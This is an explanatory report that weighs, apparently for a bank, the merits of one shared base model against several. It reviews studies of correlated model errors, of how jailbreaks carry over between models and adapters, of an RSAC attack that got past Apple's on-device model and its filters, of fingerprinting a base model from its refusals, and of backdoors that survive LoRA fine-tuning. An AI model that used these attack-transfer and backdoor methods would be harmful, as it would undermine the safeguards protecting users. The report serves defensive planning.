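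*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

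Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. That is about ten times the 126 or so expected if the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, and about 100 standard deviations above it. Eight versions failed together on two inputs.

The programmers had made similar mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one overlooked the same special case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain why the students made the same mistakes.

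The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misstating what it had done. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that calculations assuming independent failures can overstate how reliable voting is, not that voting is useless.

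Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together without any contact between their authors. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs people might write that fail on input x. One program picked at random fails on x with probability θ(x), and two picked separately both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

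P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average of θ and Var(θ) is its variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs from input to input. Failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, which is almost never true. In terms of the earlier formula, ρ is Var(θ) divided by p(1 − p).

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, with the two conditions equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if their results were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They both land tails 26% of the time because they face the same conditions, even though neither coin affects the other.

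Shared mistakes can make voting much less effective. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a program fails on average on 2 in 10,000 inputs, and no input makes more than 10% of programs fail. A vote among five programs cuts failures about 100-fold, whereas the formula for independent failures predicts a cut of more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the 5 needed if failures were independent. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

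These results describe programs picked at random. A buyer can choose more carefully, because two particular programs may fail on entirely different inputs. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the theory to programs developed by deliberately different methods, and found that they are less likely to fail together. In a related point about hardware, Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Hardware designers therefore look for causes that could affect every copy and change the design to remove them, instead of hoping that the copies will differ enough.

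### Models from different companies

Language models from different companies are a little like those 27 programs, since separate teams build them for much the same purpose from much the same public text. Kim and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong answer.

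| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Added agreement, same company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added agreement, same base architecture | 0.076 | not measured |

The chance rates differ because most of the Hugging Face questions had ten options and the HELM questions had four. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance.

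Agreement also rose with accuracy. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression implies that if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on wrong answers is about 13 percentage points higher, roughly six times the effect of having the same developer. On Hugging Face, the same gain in accuracy adds about 5 points, slightly less than sharing a company or an architecture. This is a problem for the bank because the models it would consider for a second base are probably the most accurate it can find.

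One pair in the data resembles the bank's situation. Meta built Llama 3.2 90B Vision on a language model closely related to Llama 3.1 70B, and when both were wrong they gave the same answer 97% of the time, compared with 60% for the average HELM pair. This suggests that shared weights matter a great deal, although it is only one pair. Company names are a poor guide to which models make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

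These agreement figures show how often two wrong models give the same wrong answer. They don't show how often both models are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. Both numbers matter for a second check. If two specialists sort a complaint into different wrong categories, the bank can see that they disagree and ask a person, but if they pick the same wrong category, nobody notices. Two wrong specialists always agree on a yes-or-no decision because there is only one wrong answer.

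A grading model can miss mistakes it would have made itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, they overrated the models that were less accurate than the grading model, because a wrong answer counted as correct if it matched the grading model's own. The effect was stronger for models from the same company as the grading model. If the bank has one specialist mark another's work, it should compare some of those marks with a person's.

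Kim and colleagues also simulated how often every employer would reject the same job applicant. Each of up to 20 employers ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random. That gap can't all be attributed to shared errors, because poorly qualified applicants should rank low with every employer.

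### Hard questions or shared training

Two models may agree on a wrong answer because they learned the same mistake, or because the question is misleading enough to fool almost anyone. Kim and colleagues' chance rate assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen, so both cases count as excess agreement. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author (Nikhil Garg) with the earlier study, tested how much this choice of baseline matters.

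Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to take difficulty into account. The chance that a model handles an item correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is now the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Every answer choice counted as an item of its own, so a tempting wrong answer showed up as a hard item. Jo and colleagues then looked for correlation in whatever the formula failed to predict.

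Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But this doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the formula estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models' errors seemed almost uncorrelated, but correlation among them appeared as the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

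The question is still open for HELM. On Hugging Face, where the models were more varied, difficulty couldn't explain all of the structure. What remained seemed to follow who had made the models and what they had made them from. Common origins therefore probably cause some common mistakes, but Kim and colleagues' raw figures overstate how many.

Correlations between forecast errors have a baseline problem too. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Subtracting the same outcome from all three forecasts inflates the correlation. For example, two forecasters who answered "50%" to almost every question would have nearly perfectly correlated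 errors, even if they had learned nothing from the same source.

If the bank only wants to know how often a loan check will fail, the cause makes no difference. A file that fools both specialists because it is hard gets through just as easily as one that fools them because of a common base. Knight and Leveson took the same view of their programs. The cause matters when the bank decides whether to buy a second base. **A second base can remove mistakes that come from the first base's weights, but not mistakes that come from hard inputs or from training data that both bases share.**

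*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) makes the point about training data precise for simple yes-or-no classifiers, though not for language models. Some errors come from chance events in training and can be avoided by retraining on the same data, while others come from the data itself. If a small group of qualified applicants makes up a fraction q of the population, a training set of n people misses the group entirely with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Every model trained on that set may then reject the same qualified person, however many times the developer repeats the training. A bank with a few hundred customers paid under an unusual foreign pension scheme could have this problem with any two base models trained mostly on the same public web text.

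### Adapters on the same base

Different adapters on the same base make somewhat different mistakes. Research groups have trained several adapters for one task on one frozen base and averaged their answers. Averaging improves accuracy only if the adapters make partly different mistakes, so the improvement is an indirect sign of how much their mistakes differ.

*LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) tested averaging the predictions of LoRA adapters trained on the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using six sets of multiple-choice questions. The adapters differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. Averaging the predictions of five adapters usually improved accuracy and made the model's confidence a better guide to whether it was right. Adding more adapters, up to 20, brought diminishing gains.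 Wang and colleagues point out that starting from the same pretrained weights already makes the adapters strongly correlated. When they used training methods that kept the adapters close to the base model's behavior, the gain from averaging sometimes vanished.

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 16 adapters on one frozen image model disagreed with each other more often than 16 fully fine-tuned copies of the same model did. On photographs of skin lesions, averaging the adapters' predictions raised accuracy from 83.2% for a single adapter to 88.0% for all 16, which removed about 29% of the mistakes. Averaging the full copies raised accuracy from 84.1% to 85.8%, which removed about 11%. The adapters' corrections to the weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions, while the full copies stayed close to the original weights and so to each other.

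This is good evidence that freezing the base doesn't force every adapter into the same mistakes. It doesn't show that a second base would add nothing, because the fully fine-tuned copies all started from the same pretrained model too. The advantage also varied by task, and the full copies were slightly more accurate on movie-review sentences. *ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) found adapters competitive with full-rank versions at picking out plants in photographs of crops.

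In all three studies, every adapter learned the same job, whereas the bank's adapters learn different ones. None of the studies compares the errors of, say, a mortgage adapter and a card-dispute adapter on one base. Training on different examples should make such adapters less alike on their own tasks, but they probably still resemble the base on everything else, such as reading dates or knowing a recent rule change. Itzhak and colleagues' finding that cognitive biases group loosely by base model also suggests this.

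### Measuring it on the bank's own files

The bank can measure the correlation that matters to it. It needs a set of files with known correct answers, which it gives to both specialists. If they are wrong on shares p₁ and p₂ of the files, and both are wrong on a share p₁₂, then

ρ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose two loan specialists are each wrong on 100 of 5,000 files, and both are wrong on 30 of the same files. Then ρ, the correlation between their errors, is about 0.29. The bank retrains the second specialist on another company's base. It is still wrong on 100 files, but both are now wrong on only 22, and ρ falls to about 0.20. The new base has removed 8 of the 30 joint mistakes. The remaining 22 are still well above the 2 expected if the specialists' errors were independent.

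With counts this small, a difference of 8 could also be luck, so the bank would want several times as many files before buying anything. Testing will not give an answer for mistakes that happen once in a million files. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. The measured ρ also applies only to ordinary files, not to jailbreaks, which an attacker picks because they work.

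For specialists that never see the same files, the bank could write a few hundred short tests of skills they all need, such as reading amounts, dates and negations. If several specialists fail the same test, the base model may have a weakness, and the bank can run that test on the base model alone and on a candidate replacement.

### Specialists that read each other's answers

So far each specialist has answered separately, but in many systems models read each other's work and revise their own. This can make their judgments more alike, whatever base they run on. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, October 2026) studied this in teams of models that write code, screen job applicants and review scientific papers. Most teams were copies of one model given different written roles, not different adapters.

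In the coding teams, one model wrote a program, four reviewers scored it for security, efficiency, correctness and readability, and the writer revised it, for five rounds. Teamwork cut the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But among the programs that the reviewers considered ready to use, certain flaws became more common from round to round, including unsafe web redirects and a weakness in how programs write their logs. The reviewers' scores also grew closer together and more extreme, and once the reviewers had approved a program, they tended to miss flaws that the writer reintroduced later.

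The same flaws appeared in teams built on different models. When Ganesh and colleagues then mixed models within a team, trying all six ways of assigning a writer and a reviewer from three models, the flaws still grew. Mixing models didn't solve the problems in the other two tasks either. In one test, the researchers instructed one member of a hiring team to favor stereotypical candidates for two rounds. The bias spread to the other members and remained after the instruction ended, even when each member was a different model.

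This is the most direct evidence against assuming that a second base will fix a shared blind spot, but it doesn't show that different bases are useless. Ganesh and colleagues tested whether the problems persisted in mixed teams, not how many individual errors a second base would catch. Their teams also talked to each other for several rounds, so the conversation, rather than the models, may have caused part of the problem.

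The bank can easily avoid that part by having its second loan specialist record a decision before it sees the first one's answer. If the two disagree, the bank can send the file to a person. This preserves whatever independence the specialists have, whether they share a base model or use separate ones.

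## How far a jailbreak travels across the fleet

A jailbreak that works on a bank's card-dispute specialist will usually work on its mortgage specialist too if the two share a base model. Using separate bases stops some jailbreaks from spreading, but fewer than one might expect, and how many it stops depends heavily on the kind of jailbreak.

A jailbreak has to reach a specialist to affect it. Customers can't message the twelve internal specialists directly, but some of those specialists read text that customers write, such as complaint letters, which can contain a jailbreak.

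### The same jailbreaks on 150 models

A fair comparison of shared and separate bases needs models that differ in their pretraining run and in little else. Chang and colleagues found them in DataDecide, a public collection of models that covers 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of training text and the rules for filtering and mixing it. For each recipe, DataDecide's developers separately pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

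They then sent every model the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts from public test sets and collected 20 answers to each. A separate model judged which answers were refusals. This gave each of the 150 models a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt. A model that refuses a prompt 5 times in 20 has a rate of 75% for that prompt. The more closely two models' lists correlate, the more the same jailbreaks tend to work on both models.

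With only 20 answers per prompt, luck would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this:

r = r_observed / √(R_a × R_b)

R_a and R_b are the reliabilities of the two lists, meaning how closely each would match a second list made from another 20 answers per prompt. The correction raises the correlation from 0.933 to 0.985 for a typical pair of models on one base, and from 0.771 to 0.813 for a typical pair from different runs.

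| | Same base | Different runs, same data | Different runs, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between the lists | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Success of the most effective tenth of prompts, relative to the first model | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| How often the other model reverses a lead of 10 to 20 points between two attack templates | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

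Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two lists have in common. That share is about 97% for two models on the same base, 66% for models from different runs on the same data, and 61% for models from different runs on different data. This order held for all 25 recipes, and every pair on one base was more alike than any pair from different runs on the same data. The same gap appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters.

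Most of the drop comes from the new run, and changing the data as well adds little. The exception was a recipe that kept only the top 3% of documents according to a filter for educational text. Its models correlated with those of other recipes at only 0.647 on average. They also broke more often than any others according to the judge, though the judge's errors make that uncertain. A base with unusual training data may well break on different jailbreaks, but not necessarily on fewer.

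Chang and colleagues also compared their 150 models with OLMo 2 1B, whose base differs in more than data and seed. The research institute Ai2 pretrained it separately, then gave it much the same later training. The average correlation was 0.636, compared with 0.779 in the table. This is only one outside model, but the result suggests that using a base with a different history may limit the spread of jailbreaks more than the table implies.

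In the carry-over figures in the second row, a jailbreak counts as reliable on a model only if it avoids a refusal at least nine times in ten. This strict cutoff probably explains much of why only 75.0% of reliable jailbreaks carry over between two models that correlate at 0.984. A prompt with a true success rate of 90% will succeed on 18 or more of 20 attempts only about two-thirds of the time, so even the same model, tested twice, would appear to lose some of its reliable jailbreaks. The 60.9% is therefore best compared with 75.0% rather than 100%.

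The third row avoids the cutoff and makes separate bases look less useful. It measures how often the 322 prompts that broke one model most often also broke another. On a different run of the same data, they succeeded only about 7% less often. The jailbreaks an attacker would most want to use also lose the least effectiveness when the base changes.

Rankings of attacks carry over less well. The test set included 91 attack templates, fixed texts that an attacker can reuse with different harmful requests. The best template on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a base, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs. A template that is no longer the best may still work very well, so this matters more for testing than for containment. If the bank's security team used a ranking from one base to decide what to fix on another, it would often start with the wrong attack.

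### Expected reach in a fleet of 20

Suppose an attacker has a jailbreak that is reliable on one of the bank's 20 specialists. If it has a chance t of being reliable on each of the others, the expected number of specialists it breaks is

expected reach = 1 + 19t

As with ordinary mistakes, correlation doesn't change this average. If the fleet has two bases, t has one value for the specialists that share the first specialist's base and another for the rest.

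| Arrangement | Expected reach |
|---|---|
| All 20 specialists on one base | 1 + 19 × 0.750 = 15.3 |
| 8 public specialists on one base and 12 internal ones on another with different data, jailbreak found on a public one | 1 + 7 × 0.750 + 12 × 0.587 = 13.3 |
| 20 bases from separate runs on the same data | 1 + 19 × 0.609 = 12.6 |
| 20 bases with different data | 1 + 19 × 0.587 = 12.2 |

Using 20 bases instead of one reduces the number of specialists a jailbreak is expected to reach from about 15 to about 12. A second base for the internal specialists protects two of the twelve on average, which is a small benefit if its main purpose is to contain jailbreaks.

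Prompts vary widely around the average. Chang and colleagues tested twelve models from three runs of one recipe, and 151 of the 3,212 prompts worked reliably on all twelve. Another 215 worked no more than one time in ten on any of them. Splitting a fleet across those three bases would give it no protection against the 151 prompts, and an attacker who tries many prompts is likely to end up with ones like these.

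Nor does a jailbreak have to be reliable to be useful. If it works on a fraction v of attempts, and attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − v)^k

A jailbreak that works 95% of the time on one specialist and 50% on another is unreliable on the second, but five attempts there would still have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The reach figures therefore apply to an attacker who gets one or two tries, perhaps through text in a complaint letter. They are too low for someone who can keep typing to a public chatbot, and for that attacker the difference between one base and several is probably smaller.

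These numbers come from a setting that differs from the bank's in several ways. The models are small, mainly because the comparison needs repeated pretraining and larger runs are expensive. Chang and colleagues cite another group's 7-billion-parameter models, which each took about 15,000 GPU hours. The judge also missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 53%, but an audit of those labels gave about 28%. Two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers themselves and found that models on the same base were still more alike than models from different runs, though by a smaller margin than under the judge's labels.

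Both models in every pair also learned to refuse from the same examples. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other safety data and found almost the same gap, but the models in each pair still shared that data. A second base from another company would have had different safety training, so its weak points would probably be less like the first one's.

It is harder to tell whether the missing adapters would raise or lower the result. The models on one base differed only in the order of their later training examples, whereas the bank's specialists learn different jobs and should differ more. But Chang and colleagues started from a base with no safety training and trained each model to refuse separately. The bank's specialists all start from one base that already refuses, which should make them more alike. The 75.0% could be too high or too low, so testing actual fine-tuned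 models matters more here than refining the formula further.

### Why similar models break on the same prompts

A jailbreak that works on one model can also work on a model with different weights. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for properties that predict when this will happen. They tested 20 openly released models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times, and a judge scored how harmful and helpful each answer was. A prompt's strength on a model is the average score of that model's answers to it.

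They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, a model has an internal representation, a long list of numbers from one of its later layers. Angell and colleagues found the 100 other prompts whose representations were closest, did this for every model and checked how far the models agreed:

similarity = neighbor links found in both models / neighbor links found in either model

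If two models each have 100 neighbors for a prompt and share 40 of them, there are 160 different neighbors in total, so the similarity for that prompt is 40/160, or 0.25.

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues then measured how well a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Their score is the probability that a prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Among the 380 pairs, very similar models never scored low, while some less similar pairs scored high and others low. Similarity and score were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters. The scores measure how well an attacker could predict success, not what share of jailbreaks carries over, so they can't be used in the reach formula.

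The bank's specialists on one base should have very similar representations, so an attacker who can test prompts on one can predict fairly well what will work on the others. Using a different base could lower the similarity score, but it might not.

Angell and colleagues also deliberately made models more similar by training one model on another's answers to harmless requests. In one case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the trained model then worked better on the other model, although the training included none of the other model's answers to harmful requests. Two companies' models could therefore come to share weaknesses if one company trained on the other's outputs, even for tasks unrelated to safety. A bank that wants an independent second base has reason to ask whether the supplier trained on another model's outputs, though the supplier may not want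 to answer.

Chang and colleagues traced part of the difference between pretraining runs to a number inside each model that tracks how strongly it leans toward refusing a given prompt. They copied these numbers, prompt by prompt, from one model into a model from another run. The two models' failures became more alike, closing about half the gap to the similarity normally found on a shared base. Assigning the same numbers to the wrong prompts made the models less alike than before the edit. Models from different runs therefore seem to learn the same general habit of refusing but differ in which prompts trigger it, at least in the 12 pairs tested, which all came from one data recipe.

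### Jailbreaks prepared on the public base

An attacker doesn't need access to any of the bank's specialists if their base is an open model that anyone can download. Tan, Wen and colleagues tested this case in *One Leak Away* (2025) with eight safety-trained models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, about the size of the bank's. They prepared jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests without querying the fine-tuned target, then measured how many worked on it. Their transfer rate is the share of all prompts that broke both the base and the fine-tuned model. Among only the prompts that broke the base, the share that also broke the fine-tuned model was at least as high.

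The transfer rate averaged 77% on models fine-tuned with LoRA, ranging from 66% to 85% depending on the base. Standard fine-tuning on the same examples gave 62% to 83%. For all eight bases, the LoRA version was at least as easy to break as the standard one, so a small adapter does not by itself protect a model. Further training on human preferences lowered the rate somewhat, to between 54% and 76%.

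Since the attacker here starts from the base and not from a specialist, the expected reach is 20t, or about 13 to 17 of the bank's 20 specialists. This roughly agrees with the 15 from the small models. The LoRA figures cover only training on general instructions. Tan and colleagues also used standard fine-tuning to train Llama 2 7B on five different datasets, including two for programming and one for mathematics, and the rate stayed between 66% and 78%. A specialist's job seems to change its resistance a little, but not enough to protect it from jailbreaks found on the base.

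These tests used a strong attack that Tan and colleagues designed to transfer. An older attack, prepared on the same base models, succeeded on average in 9% to 40% of tests on the standard fine-tuned models. A bank should plan for the strong attack because it is now public, but a casual attacker would have less success.

Jailbreaks prepared on a different base were usually weaker, but many source-target combinations still had transfer rates above 60%. The least effective source, Llama 2 13B, averaged about 37% on models built from other bases. At those rates, a jailbreak prepared on a different base would break roughly 7 to 12 of 20 specialists. Tan and colleagues measured these cross-base rates on models with standard fine-tuning and did not repeat the comparison with LoRA.

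Tan and colleagues also propose a defense: the organisation secretly rearranges and rescales the base's weights before fine-tuning. On four bases with standard fine-tuning, this lowered the transfer rate from 67–89% to 18–31%, with no noticeable loss of quality on ordinary tasks. Six existing defenses left the rate at 47% or more. When Tan and colleagues simulated an attacker who guesses at the rearrangement, the best of ten guesses achieved a transfer rate of about 30% on average.

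This effect is large for a step that takes little compute, and it is slightly puzzling. The rearranged base gives exactly the same answers as the original, including to jailbreaks, so the protection can only come from differences in how the later fine-tuning proceeds. I would want to see the result repeated with LoRA before relying on it.

 The bank would have to run that test itself.

The defense also protects only against outsiders who have the public version of the base. If all 20 specialists run on one secretly rearranged base, a jailbreak found by prompting the card-dispute specialist can be tried on the other 19, which have the same base weights.

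### Adapters trained to resist

An adapter can change which jailbreaks work if it is trained to do so. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters to defend against one class of automated attack. Without the adapters, one such attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests with Qwen2.5 7B, 38% with Llama 3 8B and 81% with Vicuna 13B. When they tried jailbreaks prepared on these models against the same models with the defensive adapter, the success rate was zero for all three.

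This looks like the opposite of the 66% to 85% for LoRA models in *One Leak Away*, but the adapters had different purposes. Tan and colleagues trained theirs to follow general instructions, as a company might train a specialist, and that training didn't teach them to resist attacks. The bank's mortgage adapter is much more like theirs.

The zero also depends on how Du and colleagues count. Their adapters push attackers toward prompts that carry a recognizable mark, and a harmful answer to a marked prompt counts as a success for the defense because the bank could trace it. One attack run directly against the adapted models produced 91 harmful answers, but all 91 prompts carried the mark, so none counted against the defense. The success rates therefore leave out harmful answers that matter to a bank that wants to stop them, not just trace them afterwards.

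Still, the result shows that a shared base doesn't determine every specialist's weaknesses. Du and colleagues suggest training the defense together with the task, which would let the bank build it into each adapter. The bank would have to check how this affects quality. On a general knowledge test, the defensive adapter lowered Llama 3 8B's score by less than one percentage point and Vicuna 13B's by about four. The defense also doesn't cover jailbreaks that a person writes in ordinary language.

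In the same tests, some guard models, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs for harm, did as well as the adapters. Averaged over five attacks and three models, WildGuard and GuardReasoner cut the success rate from 53% to 1% or less, while LlamaGuard cut it only to about 25%. The three guards took up 14 to 29 GB of memory, roughly as much as a second 16 GB base, and WildGuard and GuardReasoner added 2 to 12 seconds per request. For jailbreaks alone, the bank would probably benefit more from using that memory for a good guard than for a second base, provided its customers can wait.

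### Other companies and other versions

Du and colleagues also tried jailbreaks from their three undefended models on seven models that weren't used to prepare the jailbreaks. The success rates were much lower than on the original models, mostly between 1% and 25%, with a few as high as 48%. Jailbreaks from Llama 3 8B worked best, succeeding on average 21% of the time on four open models and 15% on three closed models from Google and OpenAI.

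That is a far bigger drop than Chang and colleagues found between bases, and the choice of prompts probably explains much of it. The 3,212 prompts in their experiment came from public collections, and nobody had adjusted them to any of the 150 models. The prompts in *TrapSuffix* came from a search on one particular model, so they exploit details that another model may not have. *One Leak Away* falls in between, since its prompts also came from a search on one base but were designed to survive changes to it. **A second base is a better barrier against jailbreaks tailored to the first one than against the general jailbreaks that circulate in public.**

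How much a second base model helps depends on who attacks the bank. Most people who try to jailbreak a bank's chatbot will probably paste in something they found online, and a second base does little to stop them. A skilled attacker who prepares a jailbreak on the first base would have to redo some of the work for the second.

Model family is a poor guide to whether a jailbreak tailored to one model will work on another. In Du and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks tailored to Qwen2.5 7B worked on only 3% of requests to a larger model from the previous Qwen generation, but on 25% of requests to Yi 1.5 9B, which another company developed. Tan and colleagues report a similar pattern for an older attack prepared on Llama 2 7B and a close relative. Its transfer rate was 40% on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B but less than 1% on those of Llama 2 13B, compared with 19% for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter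 model and 22% for Baichuan's.

This is partly because some targets are harder to break than others. Yi was easy to break with jailbreaks from every source, while Llama 2 13B was hard. But the comparison also fits what Chang and colleagues found, because models of different sizes in one family often come from separate pretraining runs. Where family members do share weights, as Llama 3.2's small models do with Llama 3.1 8B, the bank should expect jailbreaks to transfer more like they do on a single base.

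### One model under many apps

Apple's on-device language model is probably the most widely distributed example of a shared base. It ships with the operating system on recent iPhones and Macs, and app developers use it through a common interface instead of supplying their own. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket*, from the security organisation RSAC, describes an attack that got past both the model's own safeguards and the filters its researchers believe Apple places around it. The attack succeeded 76% of the time over 100 test prompts.

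The 76% is a share of prompts, and RSAC did not test the attack app by app, so the figure can't serve as a transfer rate. The apps were exposed because every app that called the model relied on the same weights and filters. RSAC estimated from app store reviews that between 100,000 and 1 million people were already using apps open to the attack. This rough estimate assumes that between 0.5% and 5% of users write a review.

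An attacker could have gained more from some apps than from others. RSAC mentions a fitness app with health data and a video editor with family recordings, while an app that only rewrites the user's own notes would have exposed less. The bank's specialists differ in the same way. A jailbroken specialist that answers questions about opening hours might embarrass the bank, but one that can look up accounts could do real damage. The reach formula counts broken specialists, so it gives the two equal weight.

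RSAC reported the problem to Apple on October 15, 2025, and had seen no sign that anyone had exploited it. Apple strengthened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. One update therefore protected every app on a device, though people on older versions remained exposed. If each app had come with its own model, the attack would probably have reached fewer apps, but each developer would have had to find and fix the weakness separately.

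The attack defeated both Apple's filters and its safety-trained model, so a guard model can fail along with the model it protects. A single guard for all 20 of the bank's specialists is another shared point of failure.

### Whether it helps to hide the base

If attackers do best when they know the base, the bank could make tailored attacks somewhat harder, with little effort, by not disclosing which one it uses. But an attacker may be able to identify the base anyway, and a wrong guess isn't always a serious handicap. In *One Leak Away*, jailbreaks from other bases often reached success rates above 60%.

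Chang and colleagues found that a model's refusals can identify the pretraining run it came from. They took one model from each of their 75 runs as a reference, then tried to match the second model from each run to the right reference by comparing non-refusal rates. With nearly all the prompts, they matched all 75 correctly. With 50 prompts drawn at random, they averaged 98% correct, compared with about 1% for guessing. Identifying the data recipe of an unfamiliar run was much harder, and succeeded for only 24 of 50 models even with all the prompts.

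This may not fully apply to the bank, because the two models from each run had gone through the same later training and differed only in the order of the examples. The experiment did not test whether a base can be recognized underneath a mortgage adapter, a long set of instructions and a filter, any of which could blur the pattern. However, Chang and colleagues cite earlier research that identified the base behind a fine-tuned model by other means, so an adapter probably doesn't hide the base completely.

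The attacker would also need copies of the candidate base models for comparison, which are easy to get for popular open models and harder for a private one. The test takes 1,000 requests (50 prompts with 20 answers each), nearly all of them attempts to get harmful help. A bank that limits such requests per account and investigates accounts that reach the limit has a fair chance of noticing before the test is complete. The attacker could, however, spread the requests over many accounts or settle for fewer answers and a less certain match.

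Keeping the base model's identity secret helps even less once an attacker can use a public specialist, because they can search for a jailbreak on it directly. If the internal specialists run on the same base, a jailbreak that works on the public one has a good chance of working on them too.

The bank could use the same technique if it bought a second product from a supplier that won't name the underlying model. It would send both products the same few dozen test prompts and compare how often each one refuses. Very similar patterns would be a reason to ask whether the two share a base. The test is weaker evidence of separate bases when the patterns differ, since the supplier's own fine-tuning or filters could have caused the difference.

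## Flaws planted in the base, flaws added by an adapter

A backdoor is a weakness that somebody planted, unlike the unintended weaknesses that jailbreaks use. It is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word or sentence. Ordinary tests rarely contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them all.

A backdoor in the shared base can affect all 20 of the bank's specialists, while one in the mortgage adapter normally affects only the mortgage specialist. In both cases, the trigger still has to appear in the specialist's input, for example inside a complaint letter.

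Adapters can also cause unintended harm. Training on harmless examples sometimes weakens a model's refusals, and a specialist that writes training examples for another can pass on traits that no reader would notice in the text.

### Why LoRA leaves a backdoor in place

Full fine-tuning on clean examples sometimes overwrites a backdoor in the base, because it can change the weights that hold the backdoor. LoRA freezes those weights, so an adapter the bank trains on clean examples can only counteract their effect.

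Luong and Chen (2026) measured the difference in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*. They planted backdoors in BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and a LLaMA model, using two kinds of trigger that worked more than 95% of the time before any further training. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples for three classification tasks and counted how often the triggers still produced the attacker's answer. The table gives the average over the three models and two triggers, with the range in brackets.

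| Task learned from clean examples | Trigger still works after LoRA | Trigger still works after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 98% (87–100%) | 36% (9–78%) |
| Is a product review positive? | 96% (84–100%) | 55% (20–100%) |
| Is a sentence grammatical? | 100% (100%) | 100% (98–100%) |

Fine-tuning with LoRA almost never removed the backdoor. Full fine-tuning often weakened it on the two review tasks but had no effect on the grammar task, so it isn't a reliable way to remove it either. The LoRA models still sorted 92% to 96% of ordinary film reviews correctly, so a bank that tested only for accuracy would have approved them.

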